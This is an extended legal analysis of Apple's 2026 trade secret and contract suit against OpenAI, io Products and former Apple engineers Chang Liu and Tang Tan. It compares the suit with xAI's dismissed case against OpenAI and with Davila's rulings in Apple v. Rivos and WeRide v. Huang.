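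OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and io Products are separate legal entities, and Apple needs a basis for suing each one because a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's acts merely through ownership. Apple alleges that both OpenAI and io used knowledge of its suppliers to benefit from its manufacturing techniques. A judge may tolerate some vagueness about which company employed a recruiter or contacted a supplier, since the defendants have those records. The Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the business, has the best argument for being dismissed from the case because it does not usually hire engineers or design devices.

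Apple's November allegations give it a much better claim against io, because Tan allegedly began consulting Apple's files in 2024, before OpenAI bought io. If he used them to plan io's products, io is the natural defendant for that period, and Apple would have to connect OpenAI to what he did with the files later.

### Whether Apple has alleged any harm

OpenAI has not sold a device, so Apple cannot point to lost customers. Apple also cannot point to similarities between the two companies' products, a common kind of evidence that a competitor used trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, in which a judge refused to dismiss trade secret claims after Autodesk alleged that ZWCAD's software reproduced the peculiarities and bugs of Autodesk's own.

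The defendants say Apple's allegations of harm are largely boilerplate. They also say Apple undercut its claim of continuing harm by waiting months to sue after its lawyer's misdirected email in February.

Apple bases its claim of harm on the head start that its methods would give OpenAI. Davila accepted a similar account in *Rivos*, where an Apple vice president described how a competitor could catch up for a fraction of the research cost. He also held that courts generally presume harm once a plaintiff adequately alleges a trade secret and its misappropriation. Rivos had argued, much as OpenAI does, that Apple needed to allege further injury.

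Davila distinguished *Cooper Interconnect v. Glenair* (2015), in which the plaintiff's own complaint showed that the defendants had deleted all the disputed information. OpenAI says it has none of Apple's secrets, but Apple has not conceded this. The argument about harm is therefore unlikely to decide the motion. Harm will usually follow if Apple has plausibly alleged misappropriation, and the claim fails anyway if it has not.

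The delay is more relevant to the injunction, for which Apple has to show some urgency. The DTSA gives a company three years to sue after it discovers the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Apple sued less than five months after the February emails.

If Apple wins, the statute allows several ways to measure what the defendants owe. Suppose Hartley's spent $200,000 on trials to develop its rye schedule, and Millstone spent $50,000 using that schedule to develop a similar loaf, which it has not sold.

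- **Actual loss:** Hartley's can recover what the misappropriation cost it. If Millstone published the schedule, Hartley's would lose its secrecy and most of its value, even without losing a single customer to Millstone.
- **Unjust enrichment:** Hartley's can claim what Millstone gained, provided that it does not count the same money twice. Millstone arguably gained the $150,000 it saved.
- **A reasonable royalty:** Instead of those amounts, the court can award what Millstone would have paid for permission to use the schedule. The DTSA ties this measure to unauthorized disclosure or use, so it fits poorly if Nora only downloaded the file.

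Appeals courts differ on when a trade secret owner can recover the development costs a defendant avoided. In *PPG v. Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass* (2022), the Third Circuit upheld an award of about $8.8 million in avoided costs, before additional damages, though the defendant argued that it had never made or sold the product. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out an award of about $285 million, partly because the owner still had its secrets and an injunction already stopped the defendant from using them. Neither decision binds Davila, but OpenAI would have good reason to cite *Syntel* if it faced damages for a head start on a device it had not yet sold.

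### The contract claims against Liu and Tan

Apple can win its contract claims without proving that it had a trade secret. Under California law, it must show that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations or had an excuse for not doing so, that the employee broke the contract, and that it suffered damage as a result.

In *Rivos*, Davila quoted Apple's standard intellectual property agreement, in which employees promise that when they leave they will return all documents and materials about their work and not take copies of anything containing "Proprietary Information". If Liu and Tan signed the same terms, Apple could easily describe Liu's alleged failure to return a laptop as a breach. Tan's copy of Apple's exit checks may be a poor trade secret, but it is an Apple document. Tan's alleged copying of an entire work MacBook would be a much more serious breach.

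A contract claim can survive when a trade secret claim fails, as happened with Laurent Pinot, one of the Rivos engineers. He had made weekly backups of his Apple laptop long before Rivos approached him, and he still had them after he left Apple. Davila dismissed the trade secret claim against him because possession alone is not misappropriation, but let the contract claim continue because he had allegedly kept Apple's files. Apple has also sued for breach of contract alone. It brought such a claim against Di Liu (a different engineer from Chang Liu) in state court in June 2025 and later agreed to arbitrate it, according to *[Proposed] Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026).

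The defendants' main argument for dismissing the contract claims is that, if Davila dismisses the DTSA claims, he should decline supplemental jurisdiction, a federal court's power to decide related state-law claims. Judges often do this when the federal claims fail early. The defendants say Apple did not answer this argument in its opposition.

Apple may not have needed to say much. If even one DTSA claim survives, there is little reason to send the contract claims elsewhere. In *Rivos*, Davila kept a contract claim against an engineer whom Apple had not accused of misappropriation. If every DTSA claim fails, a dismissal on this ground would not decide whether Liu or Tan broke his agreement, and Apple could sue them again in state court.

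### What California's mobility law protects

California law gives some support to OpenAI's defense of employees' right to change jobs. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes a contract void to the extent it restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow restraints on employees.

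Apple therefore cannot enforce a promise by Tan never to design phones for a competitor. It also cannot keep him from that work by arguing that his new job will inevitably lead him to use what he knows. Some states accept that theory, called inevitable disclosure, but Tishler explains that a California appeals court rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a ban on competing.

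Section 16600 does not give departing employees a right to take documents or break a valid promise of confidentiality. It also protects employees less while they are still employed than after they leave. Apple sued its former chip designer Gerard Williams in 2019, alleging that he breached his contract by planning a competing business, and a judge tentatively refused to dismiss the claim, according to MacRumors' *Apple Gains Footing in Court Feud With Former iPhone Chip Architect* (2020). That decision could be relevant here because Tan reportedly began work on the hardware venture before he left Apple.

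In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement so broad that it effectively barred a man from working in his field. Apple risks the same result if it tries to use its contracts to stop Tan from using general knowledge of suppliers and manufacturing. The risk is much smaller for a claim over a laptop or a set of files, because Tan and Liu could do their new jobs without them.

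### Possible outcomes for each claim

Davila would most likely have issued a mixed ruling on the July complaint, letting the claims against Liu continue but requiring more detail for some of those against Tan and the companies. Dismissal with prejudice would have been surprising for a first complaint. In *Rivos*, he gave Apple another chance after it had already amended its complaint twice. The defendants later withdrew this motion, but the same outcomes would be possible if they challenged an amended complaint.

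| Claim | Denial | Partial dismissal | Dismissal with leave to amend | Dismissal with prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTSA claim against Liu | The claim continues toward trial | Apple continues with identified files but loses its vague categories | Apple can describe the files and their value more precisely | The claim ends, but Apple can still pursue the contract claim |
| DTSA claim against Tan | The claim continues toward trial | Apple might keep the interview about the unreleased project but lose the request for parts | Apple can add what candidates disclosed and what Tan copied | The claim ends, but Apple can still pursue the contract claim |
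| DTSA claim against OpenAI | OpenAI remains exposed to damages and an injunction | Apple might keep its claim over Liu's work but lose the supplier allegation | Apple can add facts connecting the secrets to OpenAI's work | OpenAI is no longer a defendant, though Apple can subpoena it if other claims continue |
| DTSA claim against io Products | io remains exposed to damages and an injunction | Apple continues only with conduct it can tie to io | Apple can add Tan's alleged use of its files at io | io is no longer a defendant, though Apple can subpoena it if other claims continue |
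| Contract claims against Liu and Tan | Both claims continue in federal court | Apple continues against one man, or over particular documents | Apple can identify the documents and promises more clearly | Apple cannot sue again over the same breaches; a dismissal for lack of a remaining federal claim would not have this effect |

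## OpenAI's defense against xAI compared with its defense against Apple

OpenAI had won a similar case less than four weeks before Apple sued. Elon Musk's company xAI had accused OpenAI of getting trade secrets from employees it recruited. Judge Rita Lin, who serves on the same federal district court as Judge Davila, dismissed that lawsuit with prejudice on June 15, 2026. OpenAI has reused many of its arguments from the xAI case against Apple, but Apple has alleged several things that xAI could not.

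Musk's companies have also filed an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI, and a Texas judge refused to dismiss it in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025).

### What xAI alleged

xAI started with one engineer, Xuechen Li (not to be confused with Chang Liu, the former Apple engineer), who had accepted a job at OpenAI. On August 28, 2025, it sued him for breach of contract, misappropriation under the DTSA, violation of a California computer fraud law, and fraud, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). The FBI had searched his home the day before, Beck Reed Riden reported from Li's court filings. In early September xAI won a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency injunction, that barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its information. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and he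 never worked there.

xAI sued OpenAI in a separate case on September 24, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI. xAI named three OpenAI companies and no individuals as defendants. It accused the companies of misappropriation, unfair competition and interfering with its business.

Most of the complaint was about Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture. Li allegedly uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account. The day before, an OpenAI recruiter had told him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she was sending him a link. xAI believed the link led to cloud storage. xAI also alleged that Li had shared secrets in a presentation during his interviews. Fraiture allegedly accepted an offer from OpenAI and then used AirDrop to copy source code to his own device. xAI said he deleted it before starting at OpenAI.

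xAI also accused a former finance executive who had moved to a data center role at OpenAI. It did not allege that he took any files, only that he knew its data center plans and "simply did not care" about protecting them. It named five more people who had made the same move.

Many of xAI's allegations about OpenAI began with "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for things they believe but cannot confirm. A judge can accept such allegations only if other facts make them plausible.

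### OpenAI's motion of October 2025

On October 2, OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the case. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that xAI had described misconduct by individuals but never alleged that its secrets reached OpenAI.

OpenAI's lawyers applied this argument to each person in turn. They said Li had uploaded the code to his own account, not to the recruiter's link, which led to ordinary hiring paperwork. They also argued that OpenAI was not liable as Li's employer because it had never employed him. They cited *Rivos*, in which Davila held that a startup was not responsible for files engineers had taken before it employed them. That ruling had gone against Apple, and OpenAI cited it nine months before Apple sued, in a filing to the judge who now has Apple's case.

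OpenAI denied that Li's presentation happened. Its lawyers also argued that the allegation would fail even if it were true, because xAI had not said which secrets Li revealed, who heard them, or whether that person had the expertise to recognize them as confidential. They added that OpenAI could be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that Li was revealing secrets without permission, and that a company would not normally suspect this of someone it was interviewing.

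OpenAI argued that Fraiture could not use code at OpenAI that he had already deleted. About the finance executive, it argued, "Mere access is not misuse."

xAI's alternative theory was that OpenAI had induced the engineers to steal, meaning that it had encouraged or directed them. Its evidence was that they talked to a recruiter around the time of the downloads and received generous offers. OpenAI's lawyers replied that talking to candidates is a recruiter's job, and that xAI had offered both men millions of dollars itself. To suggest that part of the pay was for stolen secrets, they argued, xAI would have to allege that OpenAI paid more than the engineers were worth without them.

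OpenAI argued that California's trade secrets statute displaced xAI's state-law claims for unfair competition and interference. Those claims were vulnerable because the statute displaces many other state-law claims based on the same facts as a trade secrets claim, even if the plaintiff has not sued under the statute. OpenAI cannot use this argument against Apple, which brought only contract claims under state law, because the statute expressly preserves contract claims.

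If Lin let the case continue, OpenAI wanted her at least to strike the passages naming the five other employees, whom xAI had not accused of taking anything.

### The February and June rulings

Lin never ruled on that motion, because xAI amended its complaint later in October and OpenAI had to file a new one. On January 30, 2026, she said her "tentative view" was that she should dismiss the amended complaint, according to LexisNexis' *US judge signals Elon Musk’s xAI may lose lawsuit*.

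xAI tried to change her mind at a hearing on February 3. Its lawyers argued that the "whole gestalt" of the allegations about individual employees supported a claim against OpenAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*. They also said they could not have evidence that OpenAI had urged anyone to steal until discovery, as Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reported.

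Lin dismissed xAI's complaint on February 24 with leave to amend. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, in a passage quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). She accepted that Li and Fraiture had allegedly moved source code to their own devices, but saw "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so". Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) summarized her ruling as a finding that xAI had sued the wrong party.

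Lin also considered separately for each employee whether OpenAI was liable as an employer. Tishler points out that xAI's success against Li weakened this part of its case. The restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, which protected xAI's code but left xAI unable to argue that he had used the code in a job there.

xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused on March 9, saying that it should have looked into the facts before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). This is a warning for any plaintiff that expects discovery to fill the gaps in its complaint, as Apple partly does. Apple did spend months investigating before it sued, though, and found messages on its own devices.

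In March xAI filed a third version of its complaint, which focused on Li's recruitment and presentation. Lin dismissed it on June 15 without leave to amend, saying further attempts would be "futile". According to Bloomberg Government, she found that xAI was trying to make "routine" parts of hiring look sinister, such as asking about past projects and working out where Li would fit best. She worried that ruling for xAI could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

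Lin also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports her view that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation. The ruling helps OpenAI less in a case where an interviewer knew that a candidate was giving away a former employer's secrets, because the DTSA treats that interviewer differently even if he did not ask for them.

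### The appeal and the request for legal fees

xAI told the court on July 13 that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Hours later, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees. It argued that xAI had sued in bad faith to discourage employees from leaving, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). There had been no reports of a decision on the appeal or the fees by early December 2026.

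Losing twice does not prove bad faith. Beck Reed Riden's survey of the cases found that most courts require both a claim with no reasonable basis and an improper motive. In *RJB Wholesale v. Castleberry* (2019), the Ninth Circuit reversed a fee award because a meritless claim was not enough without evidence of an improper motive. After Lin dismissed its complaint, xAI asked for time to investigate. OpenAI could cite that request as evidence of bad faith, but such fee awards are rare.

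OpenAI may have the same remedy in mind when it calls Apple's lawsuit "baseless and pretextual". That remedy would be much harder to get against Apple, because Apple's claim against Chang Liu has a reasonable basis in his own messages, regardless of how Apple feels about losing staff.

The appeal could matter more to Apple than the fees because a published Ninth Circuit opinion would bind Davila, while he can choose whether to follow the reasoning of Lin, a fellow trial judge. If the appeals court agreed with Lin about interview questions, OpenAI could use the decision at later stages of Apple's case. If it found that a pattern of departures, downloads and recruiter contacts was enough to support a claim, Apple's claims against the companies would be much more likely to survive.

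### The two defenses argument by argument

| Issue | OpenAI's position against xAI | OpenAI's position against Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of secrets | A minor point. xAI did not say which secrets were in Li's presentation | The leading argument. Apple lists general categories of product development |
| Acts by individuals | Li and Fraiture acted without any involvement by OpenAI | Liu was helping Apple, and Tan conducted ordinary interviews |
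| Acquisition or use by OpenAI | Li never worked there, and Fraiture deleted the code before he started | Apple does not allege that Liu disclosed a file to OpenAI or that any candidate revealed a specific secret |
| Motive | xAI is "hemorrhaging talent" and wants to frighten people out of leaving | Apple is losing staff and wants to make up for its failures in AI |
| Public messaging | Accused Musk of harassment and put a recruiter's emails in a court filing | Called the lawsuit "oddly personal" and published emails and iMessages on its website |

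The first row probably differs because the two cases involve different kinds of information. Source code is easy to identify, and few people would doubt that a leading chatbot's code contains trade secrets, so OpenAI had little to gain by disputing that. Apple's claims include supplier relationships and manufacturing know-how, which are much harder to separate from what experienced engineers know. The argument is weaker against the logic-board presentation, which is almost as easy to identify as source code.

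OpenAI treats the accused individuals differently in the two cases because its relationship with them differs. In the xAI case, it could distance itself from Li, whose offer it had withdrawn, and call his alleged conduct a "smokescreen" for the lack of a case against the company. Liu and Tan are its employees and co-defendants, and they joined its motion. OpenAI therefore has to argue both that it did not receive Apple's secrets and that the two men did nothing wrong. If the evidence against Liu gets worse, OpenAI might prefer to say he acted alone, which would be awkward after arguing that he was only helping Apple.

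OpenAI's two defenses are most alike on motive. In its answer to xAI's complaint, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "does not need or want anyone's" trade secrets, that employees had a right to change jobs, and that xAI was suing to distract from its own failures in AI. Ten months later, its lawyers told Davila that OpenAI had "no use, need or desire" for Apple's secrets and wanted to hire the best engineers, "many of whom have decided to leave Apple", according to MLex's *OpenAI calls Apple's US trade secret case rotten to its core*.

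OpenAI is right that both xAI and Apple were losing employees. But Lin's reported reasons for dismissing xAI's complaints were about what xAI had failed to allege, not why it sued. Davila doesn't have any more reason than Lin did to consider the plaintiff's motives at this stage.

OpenAI also blamed both plaintiffs' security. It said that xAI had employees use personal messaging apps on personal devices for work, and sometimes kept sending information to those devices after people left. It later made a similar complaint about Apple, involving iCloud accounts and residual access. This could be a serious argument at trial in some cases, but OpenAI did not include it among the grounds for its motion against xAI.

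OpenAI's public accounts of what happened before each lawsuit are harder to reconcile. In 2025 it complained that its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI which information was at issue, and that xAI sued without answering. Apple makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which never addressed the substance of Apple's February letter. OpenAI's reason was the confusion over names, but the letter gave it the chance it had wanted in the xAI dispute to investigate before being sued.

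The documents OpenAI released in 2025 were more useful to it than those it released in 2026. The recruiter's emails directly addressed xAI's suspicion about the cloud link, which OpenAI says opened a folder about pay and benefits that Li could not upload to. Liu's iMessages do not explain the downloads Apple is suing over. In its 2025 answer, OpenAI also said it requires every new employee to agree not to bring in a former employer's confidential information. Publishing that agreement would have supported its defense of Tan better than the unsupported statement it made in August.

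After the June ruling, OpenAI told reporters that xAI's case had been "yet another front in Mr. Musk's ongoing campaign of harassment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*. OpenAI has no such history with Apple, whose phones and computers still offer ChatGPT. That may be one reason OpenAI's lawyers have had to say more about Apple's staffing and AI troubles.

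Press accounts of the briefs in Apple's case do not mention either side citing Lin's rulings in the xAI case. MacRumors, for example, reported that Apple cited *Quintara* in its opposition but did not mention xAI. The briefs total 84 pages and may well cite the xAI rulings, since OpenAI had an obvious reason to bring up a recent win in the same court and Apple had good grounds for saying that its own case was different.

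### The facts that could lead to a different result

Apple sued Liu and Tan as well as the companies. Even if Davila adopted all of Lin's reasoning about OpenAI, the claims against the two men would remain, because Lin considered only a company's conduct. xAI, for example, could not defeat OpenAI's motion to dismiss, but in its separate case against Li, the court that issued the restraining order found that xAI was likely to succeed, according to Beck Reed Riden.

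The timing of the alleged downloads is also much better for Apple than it was for xAI. Li never joined OpenAI, and Fraiture had deleted the code before he joined. Liu allegedly opened Apple's network storage and took dozens of files while he was working for OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot reuse the argument from *Rivos* that it made against xAI. OpenAI had also quoted Davila's statement that an engineer's "mere possession" of old files did not show that he had used them. That does not help much with Liu, because Apple accuses him of improperly acquiring files, not just of keeping them.

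Apple still has to connect the downloads to Liu's job, and Lin's employee-by-employee approach suggests she would look hard for that connection. Liu's role designing hardware makes the connection easier to find than it was in xAI's allegations about its finance executive.

Tan's position matters most to the claim about interviews. In 2025 OpenAI could argue that xAI had not identified who saw Li's presentation or whether that person could tell what was confidential. Apple names the interviewer as Tan, a former Apple vice president who allegedly used its internal codenames in his questions. If a candidate described an unreleased project to him, OpenAI could hardly argue that he had no reason to know it was secret.

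If Apple is right, the requests also went further than those in the xAI case. Suppose Millstone's head baker asks Nora at her interview how she improved Hartley's rye loaf. Lin wanted to protect this kind of question, because an employer cannot judge a baker without asking about her baking. Now suppose the head baker used to run Hartley's kitchen, knows that the fermentation schedule is secret, and asks Nora to bring a copy. If she brought it, a judge could hold Millstone responsible without making ordinary interviews any riskier.

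Apple's allegations fall between these examples. OpenAI says Tan wanted to see parts from products already on sale, which would be closer to asking about past work. Requests for prototypes and design files would be closer to asking for the schedule. Apple still needs a candidate who complied, and its allegation that one saved files hours before meeting Tan is more promising than anything reported from xAI's complaint.

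Apple also has better sources than xAI had. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Apple says messages on the devices of employees OpenAI was recruiting confirm many of its allegations. xAI had to guess what a recruiter's link was for, and OpenAI had an ordinary explanation for it. Apple is also guessing in places, particularly about what happened inside OpenAI, but it has Liu's own words about his access and the wording of Tan's requests.

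Nothing reported in the xAI case resembles Apple's claim about the metal-finishing supplier. If someone working for OpenAI lied to a supplier to get Apple's process, that would be an act by the company, which Lin found missing in the xAI case. Apple would still need to meet the rule on describing fraud and show that OpenAI obtained a secret rather than finished parts.

Some of Apple's allegations would be no stronger than xAI's. Lin was not persuaded by eight employees leaving at around the same time, and more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI would not be enough by themselves either. In Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope*, Mark Lemley said that coaching employees on how to leave is legal in California too, and may be good business practice. Apple's description of a company-wide pattern also resembles xAI's "gestalt" argument.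 A pattern can make an act by OpenAI more believable only if Apple has alleged that act.

Proving use may eventually be easier for Apple than it would have been for xAI. Beck Reed Riden explains that outsiders can hardly tell whether stolen code shaped an AI model, since even the developers do not fully understand how their models work. Apple's engineers will be able to buy an OpenAI speaker and take it apart, but not before 2027. Apple's November allegations may make that wait less important. xAI never described anyone at OpenAI working with its information, whereas Apple now says that Tan put Apple's manufacturing costs into material about the defendants' own devices.

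## How judges have ruled in similar cases about departing employees

Besides Judge Lin's rulings in the xAI case, Judge Davila can draw on two similar cases of his own. In *Apple v. Rivos*, which began in April 2022, he ruled on a motion to dismiss much like OpenAI's. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, which began in November 2018, one self-driving car company accused another of stealing its source code. A third case, *Apple v. Shi*, is before Judge Eumi Lee in the same San Jose court, according to Law360's *Apple Inc. v. Shi et al* (2025). Apple filed it in August 2025 against a former Apple Watch engineer and the Chinese phone maker Oppo.

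### Engineers who took files with them

In *Rivos*, Davila reached different results for the six engineers Apple had claims against when he ruled. The table is based on his August 11, 2023, order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Engineer | What Apple alleged | DTSA claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricky Wen | After accepting Rivos's offer, he moved 390 gigabytes to a personal drive, about half of it his own photos and videos, and put nearly 400 files about codenamed chips on his Google Drive | Continued | Continued |
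| Jim Hardage | He copied 37 gigabytes to external drives in the days before he resigned | Continued | Continued |
| Prabhu Rajamani | He kept copying chip designs to external drives until his last day | Continued | Continued |
| Laurent Pinot | He kept weekly backups that he had started months before Rivos contacted him | Dismissed | Continued |
| Weidong Ye | He saved source code to his iCloud drive at an unknown time and could still open it | Dismissed | Dismissed |
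| Kai Wang | He confirmed that two synced iCloud folders contained Apple files | None | Continued |

Timing was the decisive fact. Wen, Hardage and Rajamani copied files as they were leaving Apple and then took similar jobs at Rivos, so Davila inferred that they had used or might use Apple's information there. He did not expect Apple to explain exactly how, because only the defendants would know. Nothing connected Pinot's and Ye's copies to their new jobs.

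Apple's allegations against Chang Liu are stronger on this point because he allegedly took files while already working for OpenAI. If Davila reasons as he did about the first three engineers, a claim against Liu should easily survive the request to dismiss. The defendants would have a better chance if they could show that Liu's case resembles that of Ye, whose only alleged act was keeping files in an iCloud account. Apple therefore has good reason to stress that Liu downloaded files from a different storage service.

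*Rivos* is less helpful on Apple's original claim against Tang Tan, which relied heavily on job interviews. The November allegation that he copied his work MacBook shortly before leaving is much closer to what Wen did. If the files synced by accident, as the defendants say, Tan's position would be more like Pinot's. But Apple also accuses Tan of using the files for more than a year, which would still set the two apart.

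Pinot admitted in a deposition that he had deliberately kept some Apple documents as references for future work and had looked at them at Rivos. Apple tried to raise this with Judge Davila after both sides had finished their briefs, but he refused to consider it because it was not in the complaint. He would probably have treated the similar evidence from Liu's MacBook the same way.

In *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang*, the accused engineer was WeRide's director of hardware. On August 7, 2018, six days before his last day, Huang copied 1,192 files to a USB drive. He also erased his work MacBook. WeRide examined the USB drive and found none of the trade secrets it was suing over, but Judge Davila still found that the company was likely to win its claim against Huang, quoting an earlier decision that "direct evidence of misappropriation is rare".

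Judge Davila granted WeRide a preliminary injunction on March 22, 2019, which requires evidence and not just plausible allegations. If he was willing to infer misappropriation from copying and erasing at that stage, he should be at least as willing on a motion to dismiss. Apple's complaint alleges similar copying by Liu.

### How Apple described its secrets in *Rivos*

Rivos and the engineers also made what is now OpenAI's lead argument, that Apple had described only "generalized categories" of information and pages of file names. Davila disagreed, because Apple had identified the specifications and designs of particular chips, including the A14 and M1, and had added a sealed statement from Daniel Murray, a vice president in its chip group. Murray explained what was secret about some of the files the engineers had allegedly taken.

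Apple did not include Murray's statement in its first complaint against Rivos. It submitted the statement with an emergency request for a court order and later made it part of its second amended complaint. Press reports of the July 2026 complaint against OpenAI do not mention a similar statement. The logic-board presentation may be specific enough without one, but a sealed explanation of that kind could save some of the vaguer claims, such as those about manufacturing methods, from dismissal.

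Apple's description would not have to cover every file. Murray had analyzed only selected examples, and Davila accepted them, quoting another judge's remark that "it's not the volume, it's the particularity that matters." By the same reasoning, Apple's November count of 481 trade secrets will not help it much unless it describes at least some of them well.

Davila also rejected part of an argument that resembles OpenAI's three links. The *Rivos* defendants said Apple had to allege that the information each of them took contained a trade secret. Davila held that this was irrelevant to whether Apple had a trade secret, though it could matter to whether a particular person had misappropriated one. OpenAI can therefore use its "same information and the same Defendant" argument to attack the misappropriation claims, but not to show that Apple has no trade secrets.

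### What connected the new employer to the secrets

Apple lost its claim against Rivos mainly because the engineers had taken the files before they worked there. In its complaint, Apple had also made the potentially useful argument that Rivos used the secrets, but in opposing the motion it defended only the claim that Rivos had acquired them. Davila therefore never decided whether Rivos could be liable for what Wen, Hardage and Rajamani might have done with Apple's designs after they joined the company.

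Apple would be wrong to abandon this argument again, because it now accuses both Liu and Tan of using its information while working for OpenAI.

WeRide had much better evidence against its competitor, AllRide. At a recruiting event ten weeks after Huang left WeRide, AllRide showed a video of a car that drove with nobody in the driver's seat, stopped for pedestrians and passed slower vehicles. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed that technology independently in that time. AllRide also put its radar on the front center of the roof, as WeRide did, though the expert said that position had no inherent advantage. Davila barred AllRide from using WeRide's secrets. He thought that, because of Huang's senior role, WeRide could probably show that AllRide knew, or had reason to know, where its technology had come from.

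The video was probably the decisive fact, and Apple has nothing like it. But Tan is at least as senior at OpenAI as Huang was at AllRide, so Davila's reasoning about Huang's role could also help Apple. The material in which Tan allegedly used Apple's manufacturing costs could serve some of the same purpose as the video.

Davila was more cautious about Jing Wang, WeRide's former chief executive, and refused to include him in the injunction in March 2019. WeRide said Wang secretly ran AllRide, but its evidence was mostly press reports and his admission that he had advised the founders. Davila added Wang that October, after discovery produced internal documents that described him as leading AllRide. Apple may have the same difficulty with the OpenAI Foundation.

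The *WeRide* defendants also asked Davila to dismiss the case. At a 2019 hearing he seemed inclined to let it continue, Courthouse News reported, and one of WeRide's lawyers reminded him that winning an injunction requires a much stronger case than surviving a motion to dismiss. The lawyer appeared to concede that the complaint contained few facts about Wang but said WeRide had since found more. Whatever Davila decided on those motions, WeRide was still pursuing trade secret claims against every defendant in 2020, under a second amended complaint.

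### Oppo's argument that it received nothing

Apple's case against Oppo raises more directly the question of whether the new employer received the alleged trade secrets. Chen Shi designed sensor systems for the Apple Watch and left Apple in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Claims Ex-Employee, China’s Oppo Stole Trade Secrets* (2025) reported Apple's allegation that he hid his new job while holding dozens of one-on-one meetings with Apple Watch engineers. Apple also accuses him of downloading more than 60 documents.

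In October 2025, Oppo asked Judge Lee to release it from the lawsuit, arguing that Apple never alleged that Oppo had received any trade secrets (Weld, 2025, *Phone-Maker Oppo Wants Out Of Apple Trade Secret Case*). OpenAI makes much the same argument about Liu's files.

Apple responded on November 3 with an amended complaint. Ritti (2025), in *Apple’s amended US trade secret complaint targets OPPO’s avoided costs*, reported that the complaint focused on a presentation Shi gave that August to hundreds of engineers at Oppo and an affiliate, InnoPeak. Someone there allegedly asked him, "how can we bypass the patent?"

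The question is less damaging than it sounds, because patents are public and engineers at competing companies often look for ways to design around them. But Apple can point to the presentation as a time when Oppo could have received its secrets, with people in the audience who could have used them. Oppo denies that Shi disclosed any, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Oppo Engineer Stole Apple Watch Trade Secrets* (2025).

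The July complaint against OpenAI apparently described no comparable event. The closest was the "show and tell" that Tan requested. Apple's November 2026 allegations are much closer to those against Oppo, because Apple now says Tan sent Apple's confidential information to colleagues. In both cases, Apple amended its complaint in response to a challenge about whether the information had been received.

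It is not yet clear how well this worked against Oppo. In March 2026 Lee heard arguments on Apple's request to stop Shi from working at Oppo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Spars with China’s Oppo During Watch Trade Secrets Hearing* (2026). By early December no ruling had been reported on that request or on whether Oppo should remain in the case.

### The evidence that AllRide destroyed

*WeRide* never reached trial because AllRide destroyed too much evidence. AllRide's email system deleted everything older than 90 days. The company left that setting on when WeRide sued, and kept it on for almost three months after Davila ordered it to preserve its records. It then waited about two months to tell the court about the deletions, while a magistrate judge considered requests for documents that no longer existed.

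In *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020), Judge Davila called AllRide's admitted destruction of evidence "staggering". The lost emails included engineers' weekly lists of the code they had worked on. Those lists could have shown whether the code AllRide handed over was the code that had driven the car in the video. AllRide also deleted email accounts and wiped departing employees' laptops after WeRide sued.

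AllRide proposed telling jurors that they could assume the missing emails were unfavorable to AllRide. Davila thought this was far too mild, because WeRide would still have no documents to rebut AllRide's account. He concluded that AllRide had destroyed the evidence intentionally and imposed terminating sanctions, which decide a case against a party without a trial. He also imposed them on Wang, because Wang controlled the company.

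Apple has accused Liu of sending a colleague instructions for destroying evidence, but its case is very different from the one against AllRide. AllRide admitted most of what it had done, whereas Apple and the defendants disagree about what happened to Liu's devices. There are also no reports that OpenAI has lost company email.

The duty to preserve evidence begins once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. Apple could argue that its February 2026 letter put OpenAI on notice before Liu allegedly told Alyssa Peng in June to have devices restored. That argument would be stronger against OpenAI than against Liu, who may not have known about the letter. Sanctioning Tan would be harder still, because he deleted files in May 2025, more than a year before Apple sued. It would be especially hard if copies survive on his external drive, since the rule on lost electronic evidence applies only when the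 evidence can't be restored or replaced.

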